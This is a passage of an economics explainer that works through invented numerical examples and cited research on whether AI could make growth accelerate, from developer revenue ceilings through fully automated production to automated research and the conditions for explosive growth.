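The size of y differs greatly between the two readings of the output variable. For GDP, it looks small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. For a single developer, y can be large, and it can include money from investors. They point out that developers' budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current sales. A developer with a better model can therefore raise money for more compute before the model has earned anything, but only while investors stay optimistic.

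The condition also assumes that compute rises in proportion to revenue, which is doubtful for buyers as large as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the two together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

### A market with a ceiling

Even if the sum is above one today, y will fall if buyers start to run out of uses for AI. The next illustration, also with invented numbers, shows how long acceleration can last when total demand has a limit. Let M be the most that buyers will spend on a developer's services in a year, and let

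revenue = M·x/(1+x), where x is proportional to K^φ

While x is small, revenue is close to M·x and rises in proportion to K^φ, so with φ above one the loop accelerates. When x is large, revenue is close to M and hardly rises at all. At any point in between, 1 per cent more compute raises revenue by

φ × (1 − revenue/M) per cent

As before, the developer spends a fixed share s of its revenue on chips at price p, so its compute grows at the rate s·revenue/(p·K). That rate rises for as long as revenue grows faster than compute, which means until the expression above has fallen to exactly one. This happens when

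revenue/M = (φ−1)/φ

For φ = 1.2 the answer is one sixth. Starting from revenue at a thousandth of the ceiling, with chip prices held constant, the loop develops like this:

| Revenue as a share of the ceiling | Extra revenue from 1% more compute | Growth rate of compute (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.20% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1.19% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.14% | 1.8 |
| 16.7% | 1.00% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.60% | 1.6 |
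| 80% | 0.24% | 0.8 |

The growth rate doubles before it starts to fall, and by then compute has grown about 83-fold. If compute quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's has, this growth would take a little over three years. Several years of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence on whether a ceiling exists. Stronger returns only postpone the peak in the growth rate, which comes at a third of the ceiling for φ = 1.5 and at half for φ = 2.

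The growth rate of revenue peaks earlier, at half that share of the ceiling, which is one twelfth when φ is 1.2. By You and Bye's approximate figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew fastest in the first quarter of 2026, when the run rate rose from about $30 billion to about $55 billion. If demand caused that peak and φ were 1.2, the ceiling would be between $360 billion and $660 billion a year for the two companies together. A chip shortage could also have caused the peak, and a different φ would change the ceiling substantially. Still, a ceiling of that size would make it harder for Anthropic to recoup its spending commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* puts the annual revenue it needs to recoup its commitments in the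 hundreds of billions.

### What would keep the ceiling rising

The firm loop can accelerate for a time, and its growth since 2024 suggests that it has. To keep accelerating, it would have to raise its own ceiling, M, because once revenue is close to M, it can grow only as fast as M does. If M rises by 5 per cent a year for outside reasons, for example, revenue growth also settles at 5 per cent. Acceleration can last only if M keeps rising by more than 1 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in compute, indefinitely.

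New abilities have raised the ceiling on AI revenue before. You and Bye suggest that this revenue may follow a series of S-curves, each climbing steeply and then flattening. OpenAI earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from GPT-3. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's revenue to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Another spurt began in late 2025, when AI systems that write software on their own became good enough for wide use. The next might come from large projects or from office work outside programming.

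For acceleration to continue, each new market would have to be worth more than the last, relative to the compute needed to reach it. That is possible while most AI revenue comes from programming, because paid work as a whole is a much larger market, but it becomes harder as AI spreads. Todd himself compares the pessimistic case to electric lights, which changed everyday life but stopped selling in ever larger numbers once every home had them. He also expects that physical work AI cannot do may at some stage hold it back.

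A ceiling would also slow the model improvements that might raise it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used for training has been growing about fivefold a year, and companies may cut their spending sharply if revenue falls short of expectations. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise says that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue rises fast enough to justify the cost.

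If AI took over all the work people now pay for, the ceiling could rise further only if buyers' incomes rose. You and Bye calculate, "very naively", that AI revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling annually. Buyers could not spend that much on AI unless the economy had become far larger.

Chip supply leads to a similar conclusion. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their own every year while the total tripled, they would use about 80 per cent of the total within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry builds data centres. To keep compute quadrupling every year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth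 dramatically.

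## What changes when machines can do all the work of production?

The firm loop is limited because the firm's buyers and suppliers belong to an economy that grows slowly, since it cannot build more workers. If machines could do every task needed to make goods and services, including making more machines, the economy could expand its workforce by building machines.

### Investment with a fixed workforce

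The standard growth equation is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the workforce, A is the level of technology, and α is the elasticity of about one third from the first section. The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both K and L doubles output. If only K grows, output per unit of K falls.

Output per machine falls as machines accumulate, but wear per machine does not. Suppose an economy has 100 machines, produces output worth 50 machines a year, saves half of that output and loses 5 per cent of its machines to wear. In the first year it builds 25 machines and loses 5, so the stock grows by 20 per cent. By the time it has 800 machines, its output has only doubled, to 100 machines' worth a year, so it builds 50 and loses 40. At about 1,120 machines, output is a little over twice its starting level and the economy builds 56 machines a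 year and loses 56. Growth then stops unless technology improves or the workforce grows.

### Workers that investment can increase

Now let the same economy build robots that can do any job a person can, and count the chips that run their AI as part of the robots. Let z be the share of all machines that are ordinary equipment, such as lathes and trucks. The rest are robots, and each unit of robots does the work of θ (theta) people. If AI labour replaces human labour entirely, L becomes θ(1−z)K, and the growth equation turns into

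Y = A·(zK)^α·(θ(1−z)K)^(1−α) = A·z^α·(θ(1−z))^(1−α)·K

The two powers of K multiply to plain K. Everything in front of it is constant as long as technology and the split between equipment and robots stay the same. If we call that whole constant A from here on, we get

Y = A·K

In the September 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek interpret the new A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. People may keep working, but their contribution to output stays roughly constant while the rest grows, so their share becomes negligible.

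This can happen even when robots are expensive. In the same model, firms start building them once the equipment per worker is worth more than α/(1−α) times the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. With α at one third, the threshold is half the cost of the robot. Ordinary growth raises wages and equipment per worker, so an economy that keeps growing eventually crosses the threshold, provided somebody knows how to build such a robot at some price.

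The economy saves a share s of its output and loses a share d of its machines to wear, so

growth rate of K = s·A − d

If A is 0.5, half of output is saved and wear is 5 per cent, growth is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.20, or 20 per cent a year. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles about every 3.5 years. These are the numbers of the first example, so we can compare the two economies directly:

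| Years | Output with a fixed human workforce (start = 1) | Output when machines do all the work (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 55 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 403 |

When machines can do all the work of production, the share of output that an economy reinvests permanently affects its growth rate. An economy that reinvests everything grows by 45 per cent a year indefinitely, one that reinvests a fifth grows by 5 per cent, and one that reinvests a tenth does not grow at all. In the firm loop, a developer that reinvested more grew faster for only a few years and then returned to its earlier rate.

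### Fast growth that does not speed up

In the example, the economy grows 20 per cent a year from the first year to the thirtieth. In the terms of the first section, φ is exactly one, so growth is exponential. Automating production removes the shortage of workers that made growth fade, but it does not make each machine any better at building machines. Growth could be mistaken for superexponential while the economy was automating, because the rate would rise from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 per cent. It would stop rising once machines did all the jobs.

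In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, growth speeds up only if A rises. The robots might then double in number one year and triple the next. Suppose A in our example improves by 2 per cent a year, about as fast as technology has raised output per worker in rich countries. After 35 years A has doubled, growth has risen from 20 to 45 per cent a year, and the doubling time has fallen from 3.5 years to 1.5. This growth is superexponential but not hyperbolic, because the improvement in A comes from outside the loop. Whether the loop could produce those improvements itself depends on automated research, which the next section covers.

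Land and other natural resources slow growth because investment cannot increase them. Their owners receive less than 5 per cent of income, so Trammell and Korinek give them an exponent of 0.05, which leaves 0.95 for machines. With technology fixed, φ is then slightly below one, and each doubling takes about 3.5 per cent longer than the last, even before counting wear on the machines. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, growth settles at 1/0.05 = 20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent when people do the work. Steady technical progress therefore gives only exponential growth once land is included, though Trammell and Korinek regard this as a technicality when land's share is so small. The limit would matter much more if machines could not make up for scarce resources. Their share of income would then rise, and output could eventually grow only as fast as people found ways to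 get more out of the same resources.

### Why outside demand no longer sets the pace

An AI developer has to sell its services to people whose incomes it does not control, and it has to cut its prices to sell more. A fully automated economy can use its own output to grow. In our example, it produces 50 machines' worth of output in its first year, and 25 of those are new machines. Its industries also supply each other, since robot factories need steel and steel mills need robots. The thousandth machine adds half a machine a year to output, just as the first did, so the return on investment does not fall as the economy grows.

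Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans today consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most investment replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the first post in a technical series, objected that everything produced today is for some person who wants it, and asked, "Who is buying a car every other day?" Someone replied that a settler who builds automated factories on an alien planet can keep doubling them whether or not the local animals want the products. That is right about what is physically possible, but the settler still has to want more factories. The replies suggested arms races and grand ideological projects, which the first reader did not regard as a normal extension of today's economy. In an economy that people control, the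 owners would have to keep choosing to save. A later section considers whether they would.

### Binder's estimate from input-output tables

The value of A in the example is invented. To find a realistic one, Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, which are government statistics on what every industry buys from every other. For an economy with a single industry, the calculation would take one line:

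maximum growth rate = (1 − m)/k − d

Here m is the value of materials used up per dollar of output, k is the value of the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output, and d is the fraction of that equipment and those buildings that wears out each year. If m is 0.6, k is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the economy can grow by 70 per cent a year. This is the formula s·A − d, where A is (1 − m)/k and s is 1 because everything is saved.

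Binder does the same for 398 American industries, using 2017 data. Steel needs electricity, machinery needs steel, and power stations need both, so he looks for the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1930s how to find the fastest such rate. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today, and construction makes up nearly 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent today.

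The estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* translate into the following doubling times, in months. Each row adds a cost to the row above:

| | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and compute have to be built | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
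| Construction and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder's headline estimate that output would double "roughly every year" excludes the last row. He measures physical output rather than GDP because prices would change radically in such an economy. The growth rate is constant for any given set of production methods, so output grows exponentially.

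The second row depends on the price of AI labour. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and works day and night, so it replaces about four full-time workers and pays for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. That figure comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in these costs cuts growth at round-the-clock operation from 79 to 46 per cent a year and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, although he writes in his essay that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

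The calculation has no separate term for regulation. The 2017 data reflect the rules American industry worked under at the time, but not any new rules on robots or AI. Binder expects regulation to slow an automated economy without stopping it, because any state or country that refused the robots would fall behind its neighbours. Erdil and Besiroglu, who find that growth models predict explosive growth by default when AI can do most or all tasks, discuss regulation separately. Binder's argument assumes that a government would gain a lot by allowing robots while others restrict them, and that no group of governments could enforce restrictions on the rest, but neither assumption follows from an input-output table.

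The table also describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* starts from today's mix, keeps people's consumption at its present level and estimates that energy production could double in about four years, then again in about two more. If investors put 13 per cent of GDP into a self-reproducing robot sector every year, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. The delay is only about seven years because the robot sector can make up for an investment 130 times smaller with about seven extra doublings, each taking around a year.

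Readers of the series doubted that chip production could double every year, because the most advanced chips depend on a few extremely complex machines with long delivery times. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of total investment and that a larger industry could make up for slow deliveries, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail. An average over 398 industries can easily hide a bottleneck at a single machine that nobody knows how to make faster. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected more broadly that the analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

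### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar describe a transition to full automation in stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. At first, AI directs human workers, perhaps advising them on each movement through phones with cameras and microphones. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold by making workers about twice as productive, making firms three times as productive, and doubling the manual workforce as office workers move into manual jobs.

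The threefold gain for firms looks high. It assumes AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* uses data on American factories in which a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. It attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could fix, such as management. Fixing them would raise the average plant's output by about 17 per cent. The two estimates measure productivity differently, but the difference between them is still large.

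In the next stage, AI-directed robots replace the human workers and can build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would first double in about a year, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it. One of their two estimates starts from American manufacturing, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of its physical capital, close to the A of 0.5 in our example. If all of that value became new capital, the capital would double in about two years. The time needed to build factories and the cost of robots would slow this down, but robots can work at night and AI could manage the factories better, so they shorten the estimate to a year or less.

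They also calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. If it did six times the work of a labourer who earns $40,000 a year, it would produce $240,000 a year and repay its $100,000 cost in five months. But new robots need new factories, and an economy that doubles every few months cannot spread the cost of a factory over ten years. They therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one to account for cheap AI engineers. They trust this method less, and elsewhere in the note they write of "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

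Davidson and Hadshar agree that robots would multiply at a constant rate if technology stayed fixed, but they expect it to improve. They estimate how fast from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it industry has made. The cost of computer chips halved after a fifth of a doubling of production, while costs in some chemical, energy and farming industries took as many as ten doublings to halve. If robots cost half as much to build, they could multiply twice as fast, and Davidson and Hadshar think this halving would likely take between one and five doublings of the number of robots. If it takes five, φ is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, and if it takes one, φ is 2. With φ at 1.2 and a first doubling that lasts a year, the equation reaches infinity in under eight years.

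Experience curves are therefore a possible exception to the claim that automated production alone cannot accelerate. If costs fall simply because factories make more, no separate research is needed. But in the industries behind these figures, engineers and scientists were working on better products while production grew, so we cannot determine from the curves how much of the improvement came from production itself.

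The final stage is nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that build other machines. Smaller things tend to reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use these rates to set a limit of days or weeks on how quickly robots could ever double. Animals are a loose guide to an industrial economy, because they eat plants and don't need mines or chip factories.

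### Energy, materials and replication time

A power station has to produce enough energy to build its own replacement before the energy supply can grow. The time this takes limits how fast the whole economy can grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* estimates that solar generation with today's panels would take about 1.57 years to produce the energy needed for everything that goes into it, so it could grow by at most 1/1.57, or 64 per cent, a year. An automated economy that ran on solar power could double every 17 months at best, compared with about 7 months for one that used fossil fuels.

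Fossil fuels could not sustain the faster pace. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The solar estimates in Part 1 assume only four hours of battery storage, which Binder has since agreed is not enough.

Better technology could greatly raise the energy limit. Part 4 describes thin solar panels that last one year instead of twenty-five and take about ten days to generate the energy used to make them. After allowing for the factories and the time needed to build them, the energy supply could double in about 16 days. Energy would then no longer be the tightest limit, but the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Chips and robots have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could hold growth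 back more.

Minerals are a weaker limit because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Copper is the main concern. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's machines and buildings would require mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. An economy ten times as large would need more than 5 billion tonnes, while geologists estimate total resources at 5 to 6 billion tonnes, including undiscovered deposits. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the parts have to be larger.

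Machines also take time to build, and this delay matters more as the other limits recede. Suppose that a machine starts working τ (tau) years after the economy has set aside the materials for it. Leaving wear aside and with everything saved, growth then satisfies

g = A·e^(−g·τ)

The faster the economy grows, the more output it gives up while its machines are still under construction. This is how growth responds when machines become more productive:

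| Machines built per machine per year (A) | No delay | Half a year's delay | Two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% a year | 70% | 43% |
| 2 | 200% a year | 113% | 60% |
| 4 | 400% a year | 171% | 80% |

Making machines four times as productive makes growth four times as fast if there is no delay, but less than twice as fast if there is a two-year delay. Delay also limits the gains in Part 3, where Binder lets the automated economy choose better production methods from those industry has already used. Robots don't need offices, and cheap labour makes some older methods attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill with many workers and few machines. With these changes, his central estimate is that the automated economy doubles every four to eight months, assuming AI removes all regulatory delay and builds at the fastest speeds yet achieved.

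Growth at any of these rates would reach the planet's physical limits fairly soon. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If an automated economy could capture 5 per cent of that sunlight, and energy use grew in step with output, output could grow about 250-fold, or about eight doublings. That would take eight years at one doubling a year, or twenty-eight years at the 3.5-year doubling time in our example.

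Davidson and Hadshar allow for far more doublings. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and end with 100 trillion, which is thirty doublings, and their middle estimate is that the robot population would by then double within hours. But power stations and factories have to multiply as well, and they start from a much larger base, so only eight doublings remain for them. If costs halve with every three doublings, those eight would make growth only about six times faster. An economy that began by doubling every year would end by doubling about every two months.

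## Why does automating research make growth superexponential?

A fully automated economy grows at a constant rate as long as A, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, stays the same. Research raises A, but people do most research today, so the pace of improvement depends little on how many machines there are. If machines did the research too, an economy with more machines would also have more researchers.

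### From more machines to better machines

Automating research adds a step to the economy-wide loop. Part of each year's output goes into new machines, and some of those machines run AI researchers. The researchers find better ways to make things, so every machine produces more. The same saving rate then pays for more new machines per existing machine, so the growth rate rises, and the next round starts with more researchers.

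Automating research can make growth superexponential because many people or machines can use the same idea at once. A new robot works in one factory, but a better design for its motor improves every robot built from then on. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, and output more than doubles if the larger economy has also found better designs.

Diminishing returns to research push the other way. Economists often write them as

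growth rate of A = c·R/A^β

where R is research effort, c is a constant and β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, an economy whose technology is twice as good needs twice the research to keep improving at the same pace. If β is 3.1, a common estimate for the American economy as a whole, it needs 8.6 times as much.

Once production is automated, even a β of 3.1 does not stop growth from accelerating. Take the economy from the last section, which grows by 20 per cent a year, and suppose that AI researchers at first improve its machines by 2 per cent a year. Their number then grows in step with the number of machines. These are invented starting values, and they give the following path:

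| Doubling of the machine stock | Time it takes with no research | Time it takes with automated research | Output per machine afterwards (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 years | 3.3 years | 1.09 |
| Second | 3.5 years | 2.9 years | 1.21 |
| Fourth | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 |
| Sixth | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 |
| Eighth | 3.5 years | 1.1 years | 3.0 |
| All eight | 28 years | 17 years | |

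Each doubling of the machines makes each machine about 18 per cent more productive, which puts the exponent φ at about 1.24. By the eighth doubling the economy is growing by 70 per cent a year. A higher β would weaken the acceleration but not remove it, because adding machines alone keeps the growth rate constant and any improvement in them raises it. Mathematically, output becomes infinite after about 22 years, but the earlier estimate of usable sunlight allows roughly eight doublings.

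### The early formal version

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) gives an early formal version of this argument. It describes two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. This happens when machines do all the production and technology improves at a steady rate that doesn't depend on the economy. In Type II, output becomes infinite on a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth, and in the paper's examples it comes from automating research.

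In their model of automated research, people make the goods, machines do all the research, and output is A times the number of workers. If A doubles, output doubles, the economy can eventually afford twice as many machines, and research effort doubles too. By the formula above, the improvement rate is then 2/2^β times the old one, so it rises only if β is below 1. With β at 3.1, growth would slow down even though machines did all the research.

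The paper itself raises this objection. If new ideas get scarcer as researchers use up the easy ones, AI could be better at fishing for ideas, but "it would not change what is in the pond". However, human researchers have to spend more and more years learning what is already known, and an AI that could absorb far more of it might escape that burden.

A second objection is that rapid invention could remove the incentive for people to do their part of the research. Suppose every invention needs a step that only people can do, and inventions follow each other so quickly that each is obsolete almost at once. Nobody then earns anything from the human step, so people stop doing it and growth tapers off. This objection holds only if some research still needs people and they do it for private profit.

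Aghion and his co-authors also show that growth can explode without full automation, provided that human tasks don't become a bottleneck. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and β is one half. Growth then explodes if a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a per cent. Jones has since noted on his own copy that a step in the proof is wrong, and thanked Trammell for a correct proof.

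### The explosion condition

The general theory says when an explosion is possible, but to judge how near one might be we need to know how much automation it takes, and in which kinds of work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues answer this in their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (number 35155). Growth in their model is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)·β_A) > 1

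The terms are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | share of the tasks in producing goods and services that AI does instead of people | |
| f_S | the same share for software research, which finds better AI algorithms | |
| f_H | the same share for hardware research, which finds better chips | |
| f_A | the same share for research on all other technology | |
| β_S | how quickly software improvements get harder to find | 1 |
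| β_H | how quickly chip improvements get harder to find | 0.2 |
| β_A | how quickly other improvements get harder to find | 3.1 |
| 1−α | labour's share of income | 0.6 |

We can derive the condition by following a lasting 1 per cent increase in AI labour once around the loop. AI labour is the product of how much the economy spends on chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how much work the software gets out of each unit of computing, so a percentage rise in any one of them raises AI labour by the same percentage.

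A 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises software research effort by f_S per cent, because AI does a fraction f_S of the tasks. Software eventually improves by f_S/β_S per cent. Chips improve by f_H/β_H per cent in the same way.

The other two terms come from AI labour's effect on output, which pays for the chips. When AI labour rises by 1 per cent, research improves other technology by f_A/β_A per cent, and output rises by the same percentage. Some of the extra output goes into ordinary machines, which raise output again, and repeated reinvestment multiplies the original gain by 1/(1−α). In production, the same 1 per cent increase in AI labour directly raises output by (1−α)·f_Y per cent. Reinvestment multiplies this by 1/(1−α) too, so the total gain is f_Y per cent.

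The sum is the further percentage rise in AI labour that the first 1 per cent rise causes. If it is more than 1, each round is larger than the one before.

When AI does all the production and no research, f_Y is 1 and the other terms are zero. The sum is then 1, which gives the steady exponential growth of Y = A·K. Adding any automated research raises the sum above 1, which makes growth superexponential.

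If people still produce the goods, the effect of automating research depends on the kind of research. Fully automating hardware research would give 5, well above the threshold. Automating software research alone would give exactly 1, and automating research on all other technology would give only 0.54. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it on its own.

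### Why the thresholds are so low

If AI does the same share f of the tasks in all four areas, the condition becomes

f × (1 + 1/1 + 1/0.2 + 1/(0.6 × 3.1)) = 7.54·f > 1

so f has to be more than about 13 per cent. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the bracket shrinks to 1 + 5 = 6 and the threshold is 17 per cent. For hardware research alone it is 20 per cent.

Hardware research contributes 5 of the 7.54, so these low thresholds depend mainly on the low value of β_H. The next table recalculates them with less favourable values:

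| | All four areas | Software and hardware research | Hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's values | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Software improvements get harder twice as quickly (β_S = 2) | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| Chip improvements get harder twice as quickly (β_H = 0.4) | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| Chip improvements get harder as quickly as software ones (β_H = 1) | 28% | 50% | 100% |

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four authors about the paper, says that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a production task. The formula gives five times. The column's figure is closer to the ratio between the effects of automating hardware research and research on other technology, which is about nine.

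According to the column, a loop only slightly above the 13 per cent threshold might take many decades to produce infinite output. Growth would already be faster by then, since 8 per cent automation is enough to double the long-run growth rate in the model.

The threshold also applies to the whole economy, so it is hard to compare with figures from AI companies. By Anthropic's ratings, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If AI did the same share of software research everywhere, that would add 0.26 to the sum.

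The formula assumes that when AI gets better at its share of the tasks, the remaining human tasks never limit total output. The paper treats these limits as important but finds that fast enough automation of new tasks could still overcome them.

### A singularity within six years

The paper's best-known result comes from a simulation in which AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks everywhere else. Output becomes infinite within six years. The formula shows why the loop is explosive:

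1 + 0.05 + 0.05/0.2 + 0.05/(0.6 × 3.1) = 1.33

Software brings the sum to 1, and three quarters of the excess comes from the 5 per cent of hardware research.

Six years is short partly because the simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, which are already fast. According to the column, the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks from human tasks, and the column describes it as illustrative.

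Hardware matters most for the 13 per cent threshold, but the six-year result also depends on β_S, which is less certain than the hardware estimate. If β_S were 1.5 instead of 1, software would contribute only 0.67, the sum would fall just below 1 and there would be no singularity on any date.

### How quickly does AI research get harder?

For software, researchers usually report r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, r is 1/β. Once AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

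Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.3-fold. Dividing the logarithmic growth rates gives an r of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The paper also collects earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues. The last column below is a separate illustration of when efficiency would become infinite if AI did all the research, compute stayed fixed and efficiency at first grew at a rate of one doubling a year.

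| Field and source | Central estimate of r | Range | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3 years |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 7 years |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 9 years |
| Mainly language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 22 years |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never |

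Only one of the five ranges lies entirely above 1. Similar central estimates also imply very different futures, because the time to infinity depends on how far r is above 1.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's values of r, 1.2 to 1.9, to calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. For this to happen in the formula behind the table, efficiency would have to start by doubling about twice a year if r is 1.9, or about five times a year if r is 1.2, rather than once a year.

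Tadepalli's result also depends on which measure of efficiency he uses. His preferred one is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) inferred this fall from the prices of a few openly available models. Used alone, this measure would make r about 1.4, but he combines it with three measures of training efficiency, which lowers the figure.

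In 200,000 simulations that vary all his inputs, software research on fixed compute becomes explosive in 49 per cent. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. He does not treat 49 per cent as a probability, because his inputs only span the published evidence. Leading developers could narrow the range considerably by publishing how fast their efficiency improves.

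The historical record for hardware is much longer. In the chip study that Todd cites, research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. That is nearly five doublings per doubling of effort, in line with a β_H of 0.2. Todd's fivefold gain per doubling of effort looks too low, since it would have produced only about an 800-fold increase. Extrapolating this record is risky because many experts think that the current way of making chips is approaching physical limits. The estimate for all other technology is the most pessimistic, but it has little effect on the thresholds because it contributes little to the sum.

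### Can research use that many researchers?

All these estimates come from periods when research effort grew fairly steadily, whereas full automation would increase it suddenly. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs now. Cunningham and colleagues write that returns to research outside steady growth still need to be measured.

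Adding researchers may require more experiments, which take compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this constraint for a fixed stock of chips. If researchers can easily make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder, growth still explodes when β is below 1 (assuming no duplicated effort). If they can do so only in part, β has to be lower. In the paper's intermediate case, for example, β would have to be below 0.6 if compute contributed 40 per cent of research effort and labour 60 per cent.

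If experiments are hard to replace, an explosion requires β to be below zero, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, even without automation. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that experiments are hard to replace if they have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones.

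The economy-wide loop relaxes this constraint because its output pays for more chips. The NBER paper's sum includes those chips, while a calculation for software on fixed compute does not. A software loop with an r of 0.9 could not sustain an explosion alone, but it could still contribute most of one that also involved more and better chips.

Spending more output on research cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Standard growth models ignore this constraint and assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion,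 even when there are already millions of them.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully go on at once. Better tools, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at the same time, raise the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual explosion happens. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

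AI researchers could probably work together better than people do, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share experiment records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit. Nobody has measured the limit well. He suggests doing so by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and recording when the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

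### Forethought's three loops

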